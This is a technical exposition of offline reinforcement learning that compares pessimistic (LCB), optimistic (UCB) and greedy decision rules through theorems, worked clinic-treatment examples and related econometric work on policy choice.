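In the discounted setting, Li and colleagues prove that about three million times SC′/((1−γ)³ε²) records are enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and that fewer than 1/25,088 times the same expression are too few. The constants differ by a factor of about 76 billion. Li and colleagues call both conservative, but the theorem, like the bandit guarantee, can't be used to decide how many records a clinic should collect.

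An experiment tested VI-LCB on a simulated gambler who starts with up to 50 dollars and bets on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. VI-LCB beat ordinary value iteration at every sample size from 54 to about 22,000, and its loss scaled with sample size to the power −0.502, close to the predicted −1/2. But the constant in the penalty was 0.05, whereas the proof for this setting requires at least 16, so the experiment supports the rate but doesn't test the penalty covered by the theorem. The data came from all states, bets and time steps, so the experiment also provides little evidence about narrow coverage.

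The coefficient C′ replaces d*(s,a) with 1/S in the coverage ratio whenever d*(s,a) is larger than 1/S. Suppose the optimal policy spends half of its time in one of 50 states. For C* = 1, that state and its best action must make up half of the data, but for C′ = 1 they need to make up only a fiftieth. The upper bounds also hold with C* in place of C′. The class of problems with C′ = 1 is larger than the class with pure expert data, so the lower bound for C′ = 1 does not rule out faster learning from experts. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C* is within roughly 1/N of 1, their version of VI-LCB has a loss of order S/((1−γ)⁴N), which is smaller than Li and colleagues' bound when N is large.

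When C* lies between the near-expert range and values clearly above 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper bound contains C*, while their lower bound contains C*−1. They conjecture that VI-LCB achieves the lower bound's dependence on C*. They could prove this dependence for LCB in contextual bandits because a large difference in record counts was enough to make LCB choose the common action. In an MDP, Q also includes the estimated value of the next state, which can outweigh the difference in penalties. They worked out a three-visit example in which VI-LCB has the conjectured dependence, but the argument has to treat large and small differences in value separately.

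As with C*, a clinic can't work out C′ from its records. Li and colleagues describe a two-visit problem with two treatments, one of which has probability 1/K of appearing in each of K episodes. C′ is close to 1 if the common treatment is better and equals K if the rare one is. The rare treatment has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the records, and in that case the clinic can't tell which value C′ takes or whether the dataset is large enough.

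### When the data miss the optimal policy

When the optimal policy uses a treatment with no records, part of the loss can remain however large the dataset is. Yin and Wang bound that part with an imaginary MDP in which any state-action pair without records sends the patient to a dead end with no further reward. The loss then has two parts: the usual statistical error on recorded pairs, and the expected number of visits from the optimal policy's first unrecorded pair onward. Suppose a fifth of patients in a ten-visit programme need an unrecorded drug at visit 8. The second part is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, for the scores at visits 8, 9 and 10, and extra records of the other drugs don't reduce it.

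Missing data can be harder to notice when the objective is the average reward per visit over an endless future, because the natural coverage coefficient compares the data with the optimal policy's long-run behaviour and can equal 1 even when the data are useless. Suppose one of two drugs, given at the first visit, makes a patient permanently well, with a score of 1 at every later visit, and the other leaves the patient permanently ill, with a score of 0. In the long run the optimal policy sees only well patients, so records of well patients alone give a coefficient of 1. But those records don't show which drug the patients took. Either drug could be the cure, and the data would be the same, as with the clinic that had records for only one of its two treatments. Any rule therefore has an expected loss of at least half the maximum in one of the two cases.

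The discounted coefficient C* reflects this failure because the first visit always has a share 1−γ of d*, so C* is infinite when the data contain no first visits. An average-reward guarantee must therefore also require coverage of the states the optimal policy passes through before reaching its long-run behaviour.

### Pessimism over a set of functions

All the bounds in the table depend on the number of states, either directly or through the counts. If a state consists of a patient's age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory results, no two patients share one, and almost every count is 0 or 1. The usual remedy is function approximation. The analyst chooses a class F of candidate value functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, and uses the data to select one. One patient's record then affects the predictions for similar patients.

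Without useful counts, it is unclear how large a penalty each state-action pair should have. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper with the same first author as *Policy Finetuning*, use a set instead. For each policy π in a class Π, they keep every function in F that fits the data, a set known as the version space. The lowest value that any of these functions gives π at the starting state s₀ becomes the policy's score, and the rule chooses the policy with the highest score:

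π̂ = the policy with the largest min f(s₀,π), with the minimum over all f in the version space of π.

A function f fits if it nearly satisfies the Bellman equation f = T^π f. Here T^π f(s,a) is the expected value of r + γf(s′,π), where r is the immediate reward and f(s′,π) is the value f gives the next state s′ when π chooses the action there. The true value function of π, Q^π, satisfies the equation exactly for every state and action.

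On a bandit, the rule reduces to LCB. If F contains every possible reward function, the version space consists of those with

(1/N) Σ N(a)(f(a) − r̂(a))² ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and ε is now the allowed error of fit. The lowest value of f(a) in this set is r̂(a) − √(εN/N(a)), as long as that is not below the smallest allowed reward. This is a lower confidence bound with a penalty of the form L/√N(a), where L = √(εN).

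The guarantee follows from the same argument as for LCB. If every policy's version space contains that policy's true value function, each policy's score is a lower bound on its true value. The loss relative to any comparator π is therefore at most the spread of predictions in π's version space.

To bound the spread, one uses an identity: f(s₀,π) differs from the true value of π by 1/(1−γ) times the average of f − T^π f over the states and actions that π visits. The data limit the size of f − T^π f on the recorded states and actions. Xie and colleagues define a coefficient C_F as the largest ratio, over f in F, between the mean square of f − T^π f under π and its mean square in the data. If the assumptions on F hold exactly, the loss relative to π is at most of order

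(V_max/(1−γ)) · √(C_F log(|F||Π|/δ)/N),

where V_max is the largest possible value. The number of states has disappeared, and only the comparator policy needs coverage. C_F is never larger than the concentrability coefficient of π and can be much smaller, because two groups of patients may share no states and still have similar Bellman errors for every function in F. With rewards up to 1, V_max is 1/(1−γ), so the bound has one more factor of 1/(1−γ) in the number of records than Li and colleagues' bound.

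The version space also avoids some of the excess caution of separate penalties, because a single function has to fit the whole dataset and can't be as low as possible everywhere at once. When values are linear in d features of the state and action and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer records by a factor of order d than an earlier method by Jin, Yang and Wang, which subtracts a separate penalty for each state and action. If the data cover only part of what π does, an extra error term appears, which vanishes if the functions in the version space agree closely enough outside the covered part.

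The threshold ε in the theorem is 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/N, plus an allowance for imperfect function classes. With a million functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 10, ε exceeds 100, the largest possible error, when there are fewer than about 4,300 records, so the version space excludes no functions.

An analyst can also use a set of models. Li and colleagues describe Uehara and Sun's 2021 method as a search for the least favourable model. According to Yin and Wang, it competes with a good policy that the data cover, so it also doesn't require the data to cover every policy. The records contain the next state, so the analyst can test a model's predictions directly. But the analyst needs a class that contains a good model of how patients change, which may be harder to supply than a class of value functions.

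### The assumptions on the function class

The theorem assumes realizability and completeness. Realizability means that F contains at least an approximation to the true value function of every policy in Π. Completeness means that for every f in F, F also contains a close approximation to T^π f.

Completeness is needed because each record shows only one next state. On average, the squared difference between f(s,a) and r + γf(s′,π) is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target r + γf(s′,π). A correct function can therefore look worse than an incorrect one when outcomes are unpredictable. Xie and colleagues subtract the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets. This removes the variance and leaves the Bellman error if F contains T^π f, but otherwise it can remove some of the Bellman error too.

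In a small example of what can go wrong, patients receive treatment A or B at their first visit. Treatment B always scores 0.45 and needs no second visit. Treatment A scores 0 at the first visit. At the second, the half of patients who responded score 1 and the others score 0, so A is better, with an undiscounted value of 0.50. First visits make up 98% of the records, split evenly between A and B. Second visits make up the other 2%, split evenly between responders and non-responders.

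| Function | A | B | Second visit, responded | Second visit, did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (true) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 |
| h | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

Let F contain Q and g. The Bellman update of g is h, because the average of 0.80 and 0 is 0.40 and the second-visit rewards are 1 and 0. Since h is not in F, the algorithm looks for the function in F closest to h. Q differs from h by 0.10 on 49% of the records, a mean squared error of 0.0049. g differs from h by 0.20 on 1% of the records, a mean squared error of 0.0004, so g is the closest approximation to its own update and its measured Bellman error is zero.

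The version space therefore keeps g however many records there are. A scores 0.40, B scores 0.45, and the rule chooses B. Realizability holds and the data cover every treatment and outcome, with a coefficient of about 25 for the optimal policy, but more data does not remove the loss of 0.05. Adding h to F makes the class complete, because the update of h is Q and the update of Q is Q itself. With enough data the algorithm then rejects both g and h and chooses A. Adding h fixes the rule even though h is incorrect, whereas adding g to a class that contained only Q would have broken it. A larger class is always at least as good for realizability but may be worse for completeness.

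Another algorithm could solve this example by checking g against the second-visit records, which contradict it. Larger problems may have no similar solution. Xie and colleagues write that completeness is avoidable only in rare cases, and they cite proofs by Weisz and colleagues and by Zanette that learning from realizability alone is hard in several settings. Yin and Wang likewise cite lower bounds by Wang and colleagues and by Zanette that grow exponentially under certain linear assumptions. Coverage of a good policy is therefore not sufficient in large state spaces, although it is in the tabular setting.

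The rule in the theorem also requires a lot of computation, because it must find the worst function for every policy before comparing policies. Xie and colleagues offer a practical version that replaces the limit on Bellman error with a penalty and improves the policy step by step, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker. The set-based approach is still in use. *OPRIDE* (2026), on offline reinforcement learning from preferences, uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as its base algorithm.

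## The objection that optimistic and greedy rules are minimax optimal too

The standard advice in online learning is to be optimistic and choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), because trying it will show whether its value is really that high. Chen and colleagues call this "inherently inapplicable" offline, where the learner can't try anything. But in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that if the number of records of each action is fixed, UCB and the greedy rule are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, just as LCB is. They present this as a challenge to earlier papers that called pessimism optimal, including the one by Buckman and colleagues.

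### One bound for every index rule

Suppose a clinic has k treatments and nᵢ records of treatment i, with at least one record of each. Every mean score lies between 0 and 1, and a single patient's score varies around its mean about as much as a normal variable with standard deviation 1, or less. An index rule chooses the treatment with the largest

r̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where r̂ᵢ is the average score and α is a number that the analyst picks without looking at the data. Let β_δ = √(2 log(k/δ)), so that bᵢ = β_δ/√nᵢ is the half-width of treatment i's confidence interval. Then α = −β_δ gives LCB, α = 0 gives the greedy rule and α = β_δ gives UCB.

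Xiao and colleagues' upper bound covers every α from −β_δ to β_δ. The expected loss is at most

12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min),

where n_min is the number of records of the least-used treatment, and δ is the solution of δ = √(32 log(k/δ)/n_min).

To prove the bound above, let w be the half-width of the interval for the least-used treatment, which is the widest. If the intervals hold, every average is within w of its true mean. The adjustment α/√nᵢ is also at most w, so every index is within 2w of the true mean, and choosing the highest index loses at most 4w. If the intervals fail, the loss is at most 1, which adds at most δ to the average loss. Xiao and colleagues set δ equal to 4w, which makes the sum just below the bound. The argument doesn't depend on the direction of the adjustment, so the bound holds even if an analyst is optimistic about some treatments and pessimistic about others.

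They also show that no rule can do much better. If the counts are in increasing order, every rule has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times

max over m of √(max(1, log m)/n_m).

When m = 1, this is 1/√n_min, for the same reason as in the lower bound in terms of C*. The extra log m matters when many treatments have similarly few records, because one of them is likely to look good by chance. The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of order √log(kn), where n is the total number of records.

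The least-used treatment determines the worst case for every index rule, but different rules fail in different circumstances. Suppose the clinic has 9,900 records of treatment A and 100 of treatment B, with normal noise and δ = 0.05. LCB picks A unless B's average exceeds A's by more than 0.244, and UCB picks B unless A's average exceeds B's by more than 0.244. If B is better by 0.2, LCB picks A about two times in three and loses 0.134 on average, while UCB loses almost nothing. If B is worse by 0.2, these losses are reversed. The greedy rule loses 0.005 on average in both cases.

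The upper bound is loose in small samples. With three treatments, it falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only once the least-used treatment has about 267 records.

### Problems on which the rules differ

Equal worst cases don't imply equal performance on a given problem. Number the treatments from best to worst, and let Δᵢ be the difference between the best mean and treatment i's mean. Xiao and colleagues derive these bounds on the expected loss:

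LCB: min over i of {Δᵢ + 2bᵢ} + δ

UCB: min over i of {Δᵢ + 2 max over j > i of bⱼ} + δ

Greedy: min over i of {Δᵢ + bᵢ + max over j > i of bⱼ} + δ.

LCB's bound is the 2b(a*) inequality with any treatment allowed as the comparator. It is small if at least one good treatment has many records. UCB's bound is small if, for some good treatment, all the worse ones have many records, since UCB then adds only a small bonus to each of their estimates. The greedy rule's bound is small only if both the good treatment and all the worse ones have many records.

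Suppose five of ten drugs have a mean of 0.8 and the other five have a mean of 0.3. Five of the ten have 10,000 records each, and the rest have one each. With normal noise and δ = 0.01, the probabilities of choosing a bad drug are as follows.

| Drugs with 10,000 records | LCB | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five good ones | almost 0% | 84% | almost 100% |
| The five bad ones | 99.6% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

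If the doctors mostly prescribed good drugs, UCB chooses a drug with a single record over all of them, whereas LCB chooses a bad drug if they mostly prescribed bad ones.

Xiao and colleagues ran simulations to check that this pattern holds for actual losses as well as for bounds. They used 100 actions with evenly spaced means and normal noise, and ran each rule 500 times on each dataset. In two datasets, one action supplied 30% of the records and the others shared the rest equally. This common action was the best one in one dataset and the tenth best in the other, and LCB had the lowest loss in both. In the third dataset, the best action had very few records, and in the fourth, the ten best did. UCB had the lowest loss in both of these.

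There is an argument that the cases favouring LCB are more common. Choose m of the k treatments at random, give them unlimited records and give the others one record each. LCB's bound is then lower than UCB's with probability at least

1 − m!(k−m)!/k!.

UCB can have a smaller bound than LCB only if the m actions with unlimited records are exactly the m worst. If a random half of the actions have unlimited records, the probability that this condition fails is one half for two actions and 99.6% for ten. In simulations with random subsets, the fraction of problems on which LCB had the lowest loss of the three rules quickly approached 1 as the number of actions grew. With only two actions, LCB and UCB were each best on half of the problems.

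This result comes from counting patterns of records, and its relevance depends on whether all patterns are equally likely. Doctors don't choose treatments at random. If they favour treatments that work, the count understates LCB's advantage. But if the treatments with few records are new drugs that improve on the old ones, the case that favours UCB is no longer rare.

### No rule is best on every problem

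In 1985, Lai and Robbins introduced a stricter standard than minimax optimality for online bandits. A single rule must perform as well on every problem as the best sufficiently adaptive rule for that problem. Such rules exist in the online setting. The comparison includes only adaptive rules, which excludes rules like "always prescribe A".

For the offline version, Xiao and colleagues consider only rules whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor c of the minimax risk, and compare any given rule with the best of these on each problem. To prove that no rule can stay close to the best one on every problem, they use two problems with two treatments. A is better in one problem, and B is better by the same amount in the other. They choose the means so that the likelihood ratio of the data depends only on r̂_A − r̂_B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between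 two hypotheses, the best rules for this pair compare that difference with a threshold. The greedy rule sets the threshold at zero, which makes its losses on the two problems equal, so no rule has a smaller worst-case loss over the pair.

Now give A a head start of h/√n_min before comparing the averages. This rule's worst-case loss is at most (h+2)/√n_min, so for moderate h it is still minimax optimal up to a constant. When A really is better, however, it makes far fewer mistakes than the greedy rule. A rule with the same head start for B does equally well on the mirrored problem. Any single rule therefore falls behind one of these specialists, by a factor of at least

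(n_min/(n_min+4)) · exp(h²/4 + h√n_min/4),

which grows without limit as the records accumulate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that any reasonable algorithm is "equally optimal, or not optimal", depending on the criterion.

The factor compares two losses that may both be negligible. With 100 records of each treatment, the proof uses means of 1 and 0. The greedy rule's expected loss is then about 8 × 10⁻¹³, and with h = 1 the specialist's is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The greedy rule's loss is about 200 times larger, but the difference is too small to matter in a clinic. In this construction, the ratio becomes unbounded only as both losses approach zero. The theorem shows that one particular standard is unattainable offline, as a later paper on pessimism also says, but it doesn't show that every rule makes serious mistakes somewhere.

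For two treatments with normal noise, the greedy rule is exactly minimax optimal, provided there are enough records for the relevant means to fit between 0 and 1. This is because no rule has a smaller worst-case loss than the greedy rule on any mirrored pair of problems. In the clinic with 9,900 records of A and 100 of B, the greedy rule's worst-case loss is about 0.017. LCB and UCB both have a worst-case loss of 0.134, about eight times as much. If either treatment might be best and the clinic wants to minimise its largest possible loss, it should use the greedy rule.

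### A criterion that favours LCB

After showing that the usual criteria don't single out pessimism, Xiao and colleagues propose one that does. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value on that problem. To define this difficulty, they assume that the best treatment is known and only its mean has to be estimated. Among estimators with near-minimal worst-case error, the smallest expected error is then of order 1/√n*, where n* is the number of records of the best treatment.

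A rule does well by this criterion if its loss is small whenever the best treatment has many records. The 2b(a*) inequality implies that LCB's loss is at most a constant times √(log n) times the difficulty, where the constant may depend on the number of treatments. UCB and the greedy rule have no such bound. Suppose the best treatment has n* records, the other treatment has one, and their means differ by 0.1. UCB picks the worse treatment at least half of the time, so it loses at least 0.05 on average. The greedy rule loses at least 0.046 on average. Neither loss shrinks as n* grows, although the difficulty does.

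The criterion nearly assumes its conclusion, because its measure of difficulty has the same form as LCB's own guarantee. An advocate of optimism could instead divide by 1/√n′, where n′ is the smallest number of records among the treatments that are not best. By the bounds above, UCB would then be near-optimal. LCB would fail on the reverse example, in which the best treatment has one record and the worse one has a growing number, because it would lose at least 0.05 however large n′ became. Xiao and colleagues claim only to have identified when pessimism helps, namely when the dataset contains good information about the optimal value.

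Estimating the best value can also be much harder than choosing the best treatment. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, make this point against an earlier proof that treated the two tasks as equivalent. With means of 0.9 and 0.1 and 100 records of each treatment, the typical error in estimating the better mean is about 0.08, but the chance of choosing the wrong treatment by comparing averages is less than one in a hundred million. Dividing by the estimation error therefore makes some very easy choices look moderately hard, and can make avoidable losses on them look acceptable.

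### Why the two minimax results are compatible

Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof that the greedy rule fails is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' theorem, because the two results take the worst case over different classes of problems.

Xiao and colleagues take the counts as given and let the means be anything between 0 and 1, so the best treatment may be the one with the fewest records. Rashidinejad and colleagues require the best treatment to have at least 1/C* of the data and leave the other shares free. Their class includes problems where the greedy rule fails because huge numbers of bad treatments have one record each, but it excludes problems where LCB fails because the best treatment has hardly any records. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, who also co-wrote the paper with Xiao, likewise explain that the results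 don't contradict each other because only Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the concentrability coefficient, C*.

A dataset with 9,999 records of treatment A and one of treatment B shows the difference. Here n_min is 1, so the fixed-count bound is too weak to be useful for any rule, including LCB. If the best treatment must have at least a tenth of the data, B can't be best, and LCB's guarantee is based on thousands of records instead of one.

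The coverage condition would help the other rules too, if they could use it. Suppose the analyst knows C* and discards every treatment with fewer than N/(2C*) records, where N is the size of the dataset. The best treatment survives with high probability once N is large compared with C*. All the remaining half-widths are at most √(C* log(2|A|/δ)/N) for rewards in [0,1], where |A| is the number of treatments. On the event that the intervals hold, the greedy rule's loss is at most b(a*) + b(â), UCB's is at most 2b(â) and LCB's is at most 2b(a*). All three are now at most

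2√(C* log(2|A|/δ)/N),

which is the guarantee LCB has without discarding anything. This is also what the fixed-count theorem leads one to expect, since n_min among the remaining treatments is at least N/(2C*). LCB's real advantage over this class is that it doesn't need to know C*.

Li, Ma and Srebro found a similar advantage in contextual bandits whose mean reward is linear in d known features. They compare pessimistic rules that use differently shaped confidence sets. The rule that generalises LCB is minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, over a range of coverage classes at once, and it doesn't need the problem's class as an input. They prove that the other rules in the family, including a version of Bellman-consistent pessimism, don't have this property. All these classes still restrict only how well the data cover the optimal policy, so the result doesn't settle whether that is the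 right restriction. Rotating the features also changes the rule that generalises LCB, and can change its measure of difficulty by a factor of up to √d.

When C* is below 2, a coverage condition can be almost enough on its own to identify the best treatment in a bandit. In every problem in the class, the doctors choose the best treatment with probability above one half, so the one prescribed most often in the data is very likely to be the best. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss from choosing it falls exponentially with the number of records, N. For C* = 1.5 and N = 100, the expected loss is at most about 0.003.

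### Choosing the class

The case for fixed counts is that the analyst can see them, unlike C*. In some clinics, the analyst has reason to doubt that the best treatment is well covered. Doctors may prescribe an old drug mainly because it is cheap or familiar, and a better one may have few records simply because it arrived last month. An analyst there can't rely on the coverage theorem for a guarantee relative to the new drug.

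The case for a coverage class is that most records come from people who were trying to make good decisions. If they had some success, good treatments have more records than bad ones. The fixed-count guarantee also becomes useless when any treatment has almost no records, even a hopeless one. Xiao and colleagues' theorems are about bandits, where it is at least plausible to have some records of every action. In an MDP with many states, the data will usually lack some state-action pairs, and a guarantee that depends on the smallest count is then useless.

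Sentenac and colleagues suggest another benchmark, which requires no assumption about where the best treatment is. They compare a rule with the logging policy, which chooses each treatment as often as it appears in the records. At the clinic this is the average result of the doctors' past choices. On the event that the intervals hold,

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â)

≥ Σ (nᵢ/n)(r̂ᵢ − bᵢ)

≥ Σ (nᵢ/n)(rᵢ − 2bᵢ),

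where rᵢ is treatment i's true mean. The second line holds because the highest lower bound is at least as large as any weighted average of the lower bounds. LCB therefore falls short of the doctors by at most 2Σ(nᵢ/n)bᵢ, which is of order Σ√nᵢ/n apart from logarithms. Treatments with few records have wide intervals, but they also get little weight.

For UCB, the corresponding worst case is of order 1/√n_min. Sentenac and colleagues show this with an example in which the least-used treatment is slightly worse than the others, which are all equally good. UCB picks that treatment with constant probability. The LCB and UCB rates are equal only when all treatments have the same number of records. With 9,900 records of A and 100 of B, the rate is 0.011 for LCB and 0.1 for UCB.

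In the normal example with δ = 0.05, the greedy rule can fall short of the doctors by up to 0.016 and UCB by up to 0.13, while LCB's shortfall is below 0.0001. In this same clinic, the greedy rule had by far the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best treatment. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid making things worse still has good reason to use LCB there, whether or not it believes its doctors found the best treatment. But matching the doctors is a modest achievement if they were doing badly, and the guarantee covers nothing more.

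The comparison changes again if the clinic can keep learning after its choice. Over T further patients, Sentenac and colleagues show that LCB's worst-case total loss is of order T/√n_min, because it may never return to a good treatment it passed over at the start. UCB's is of order √(kT) when T is much larger than the original dataset. With 9,900 records of A, 100 of B and a million further patients, this gives 100,000 for LCB and about 1,400 for UCB, without constants or logarithms. For a single decision, which is the offline problem, both rules have the same rate, 1/√n_min, and trying B has no value beyond the result for that patient. Sentenac and colleagues' own algorithm chooses LCB's treatment by default and UCB's only when the possible loss is acceptable.

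## Other decision rules that use the same data

LCB, UCB and the greedy rule each give every treatment a single number. A clinic could instead choose a policy by how it performs across the whole confidence set, which contains every combination of mean scores that is plausible given the data. Pessimism about return is only one way to do this.

### Return, regret and improvement

Suppose a clinic has so many records of its established treatment A that it knows A's mean is 0.5. A newer treatment B has an average of 0.6 and a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1. The table shows two worlds, one where B's mean is 0.2 and one where it is 1. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in the same world.

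| Policy | Return if B is poor | Return if B is good | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B for 62.5% of patients, A for the rest | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Maximin return, LCB's criterion, selects A. Minimax regret selects B if every patient must get the same treatment, and the mixture in the last row if the clinic can randomise.

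Maximin return and minimax regret agree in a single known world, because regret is a constant minus return. Across a confidence set, the best achievable return differs between worlds, so the two criteria can disagree. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with two actions that have equal worst-case regret but different lower bounds. For example, if one action's return lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other's between 0 and 1, each has a worst-case regret of 0.6. Choosing between them with equal probability minimises worst-case regret, at 0.3, whereas always choosing the first maximises worst-case return. Jiang and Xie regard the choice of criterion as a matter of preference and recommend judging an algorithm by the one it optimises.

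With a separate interval for each treatment, the worst-case regret of treatment i is the highest upper bound among the other treatments minus i's lower bound, or zero if that is negative. For every treatment except the one with the highest upper bound, the lower bound is subtracted from the same number, so among these treatments the one with the highest lower bound has the smallest worst-case regret. Apart from ties, minimax regret without randomisation therefore selects either LCB's choice or UCB's. For two treatments with intervals symmetric around their averages, it selects the one with the higher average, as the greedy rule does.

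A third rule maximises the worst-case improvement over a fixed baseline, such as the doctors' current policy. Suppose the current programme and a proposed programme X both use the same follow-up drug, whose effect is uncertain, and programme Y doesn't use it.

| Programme | Return if the drug is weak | Return if the drug is strong | Lowest return | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
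| X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Maximin return selects Y, although Y might be much worse than the doctors' current programme. The improvement criterion selects X, because the uncertainty about the drug cancels out when X is compared with the current programme. The current programme has an improvement of zero in every world, so the selected policy can't be worse than it as long as the confidence set contains the truth. LCB's guarantee is weaker because it allows the selected policy to do slightly worse than the current programme.

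This criterion is known as relative pessimism. Jiang and Xie credit the general version to work by Bhardwaj and colleagues in 2023, and a version that needs no model of the environment to work by Cheng and colleagues in 2022, whose algorithm is called Adversarially Trained Actor Critic. The second version relies on an identity for the improvement over the policy that generated the data:

J(π) − J(π_D) = (1/(1−γ)) · average over the data of [Q^π(s,π) − Q^π(s,a)],

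where π_D is the data-generating policy, a is the recorded action and Q^π(s,π) is the value of following π from state s. The learner doesn't know Q^π, so it uses whichever function makes the improvement smallest among those that fit the data. To compete with other policies as well, the method needs the data to cover the baseline, which they do automatically when the baseline is π_D. Jiang and Xie add that the practical implementation updates its value estimates in a way that breaks the theoretical guarantee.

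### When only the optimal values are known

Some popular algorithms estimate only Q\*, the value function of the optimal policy. Their confidence set contains candidates for Q\*, which give no direct information about the values of other policies. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that the usual form of pessimism, which picks the candidate with the lowest optimal value and acts as if it were true, can fail badly in this setting. The paper calls this method "value-centric pessimism" and uses "policy-centric pessimism" for maximin return.

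One of their examples has two treatments and two candidate worlds. With their parameter Δ set to 0.01, the returns are:

| Treatment | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 |

The best return is lower in World 2, so value-centric pessimism assumes World 2 and prescribes y, which loses a full point if World 1 is true. Policy-centric pessimism prescribes x, which loses at most 0.02.

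The advantage of policy-centric pessimism in this example depends on the clinic prescribing a single treatment to every patient. If the clinic can randomise, half the patients get each treatment under maximin return. This raises the lowest return only from 0.49 to 0.50, but loses 0.5 in World 1. Under minimax regret, about 2% of patients get y, and the loss is never more than 0.02.

The rule that Liu and colleagues derive is a form of minimax regret that takes coverage into account. One version chooses a distribution over policies that minimises

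the largest value, over candidate models M, of (regret in M)/√D(M).

D(M) measures how far functions in the confidence set can differ from M on the states and actions that M's own best policy visits. In the example with x and y, √D(M) is 0.51 in both worlds, so the rule gives the same mixture as minimax regret. In the first table, where the clinic knows A's mean exactly, D is zero in the world where A is best. Any regret in that world makes the ratio infinite, so the rule is to give everyone A. Treatments with poor coverage get less weight because the candidates differ more on them.

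If the confidence set contains the true Q*, the expected loss is at most the minimised ratio times √D for the true model. Under suitable conditions, D is of order C*/n for n records, ignoring horizon and logarithmic factors. The ratio reflects how hard the decision is after estimation, and it can stay large even when the estimates are accurate.

Liu and colleagues prove this with a problem in which two drugs score almost the same at the first visit, 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The slightly better drug leads to a ward where a well-recorded follow-up scores 1. The other drug leads to a ward where that follow-up scores 0 and one of two untested follow-ups scores 1 and the other −2. Both wards have an optimal value of 1, so knowing the optimal values doesn't help to choose a drug. Confusing the two drugs then loses about half a point instead of Δ.

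When the data cover the optimal policy and the function class contains Q* and is complete, achieving a loss of ε in this problem requires at least on the order of (1/ε)·min(√S, 1/Δ²) records, where S is the number of states. This lower bound does not apply to pessimism over value functions for every policy, which requires stronger assumptions about the function class. For Q* alone, Liu and colleagues need a further condition, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or an objective with a divergence penalty.

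### Recommendations with a guarantee

Economists have studied similar choices of treatments and policies. Opocher (2026) traces the use of the minimax criterion for policy choice to Charles Manski's 2004 work on treatment rules in *Producing Policy Recommendations*. Manski studied rules that apply the greedy rule within each group of people, picking the treatment with the highest average outcome for that group.

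The standard criterion in this literature is worst-case expected regret, which also defines the minimax risk. It differs from minimax regret over a confidence set, where the worst case depends on the data already observed. Opocher points out that a bound on expected regret is a guarantee about the procedure, not about the recommendation from any one sample. The worst case may also be a population that few people would find plausible.

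Other economists want each recommendation to come with its own guarantee. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, choose the policy with the largest

estimated welfare − k · standard error,

and report that number as a lower bound on the policy's welfare. They set k so that the bounds hold for all policies at once with probability 1 − α, at least approximately. Because k comes from the joint distribution of the errors, it can be smaller than a union bound would require when the estimates are strongly correlated.

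Their regret bounds follow the same pattern as the bandit bounds. For p policies and n observations, they are of order √(log p/n) times a standard error scaled by √n. This standard error is the largest of any policy when k = 0 and the smallest among the optimal policies when k is large enough.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to US social programmes, using estimates of the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. Among programmes for people over 25, the highest estimate is 1.39, for a package of support services. Its standard error is 1.11, which puts the lower bound at −2.14. The rule gives 97% of the budget to Medicaid for single adults, which has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04, and most of the rest to job training. The lower bound for this allocation is 1.04.

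For younger people, the greedy rule gives the whole budget to the preschool programme Head Start, with an estimate of 1.84 and a lower bound of 0.48. The lower-bound rule splits it roughly equally between Head Start and a college grant, which lowers the estimate to 1.64 but raises the lower bound to 0.76. The bound rises because the errors of the two estimates are assumed to be independent and partly cancel. Bandit LCB has no such gain from mixing, because its separate intervals allow all the treatments to be at their lower ends at the same time. The lower bound of a mixture is therefore the average of the separate bounds.

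Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, give a more general argument for using confidence sets in this way. Let θ stand for the unknown facts, Y for the data and δ(Y) for the recommended action. A certificate R(Y) is an upper limit on the action's loss L that satisfies

P(L(δ(Y),θ) ≤ R(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

in every world the analyst considers possible. Andrews and Chen prove that for any recommendation with a certificate, some confidence set leads to a recommendation whose certificate is at least as tight. The method is to choose the action whose worst loss over that set is smallest, and to report that worst loss.

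To prove this, consider any certified recommendation and the set of all θ for which its loss is at most R(Y). This set contains the true θ whenever the certificate is correct, so it is a confidence set with level 1 − α. The recommended action's worst loss over the set is at most R(Y), and the action with the smallest worst loss does at least as well. (If no action attains the minimum, some action comes arbitrarily close.) An analyst who must supply a guarantee therefore loses essentially nothing by considering only confidence-set decisions.

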